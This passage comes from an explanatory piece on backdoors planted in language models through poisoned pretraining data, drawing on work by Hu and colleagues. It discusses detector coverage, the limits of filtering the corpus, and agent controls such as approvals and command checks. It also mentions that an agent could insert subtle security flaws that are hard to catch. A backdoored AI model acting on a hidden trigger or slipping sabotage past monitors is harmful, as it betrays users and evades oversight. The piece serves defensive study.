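(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%

If the detector finds 20% of the backdoors that real attackers plant, the chance falls only to 8.2%. Developers can measure the detector on backdoors they plant themselves, but they have to assume that attackers' backdoors are similar.

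Filtering the corpus before pretraining has a similar limit. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount of poisoned text for the weaker backdoor by a factor of 200, the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked after post-training fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with one run for each amount. A filter that caught 99.5% of the poisoned text might therefore still leave a weak backdoor.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limited permissions, human approval for risky operations, and a check of each command before it runs. These controls don't remove the backdoor, but they can block its effects even if nobody knows the trigger. They work best when the harmful action is easy to recognize, as an unexpected command often is. A coding agent that inserted a subtle security flaw into a program would be harder to catch, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can produce such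 an agent.
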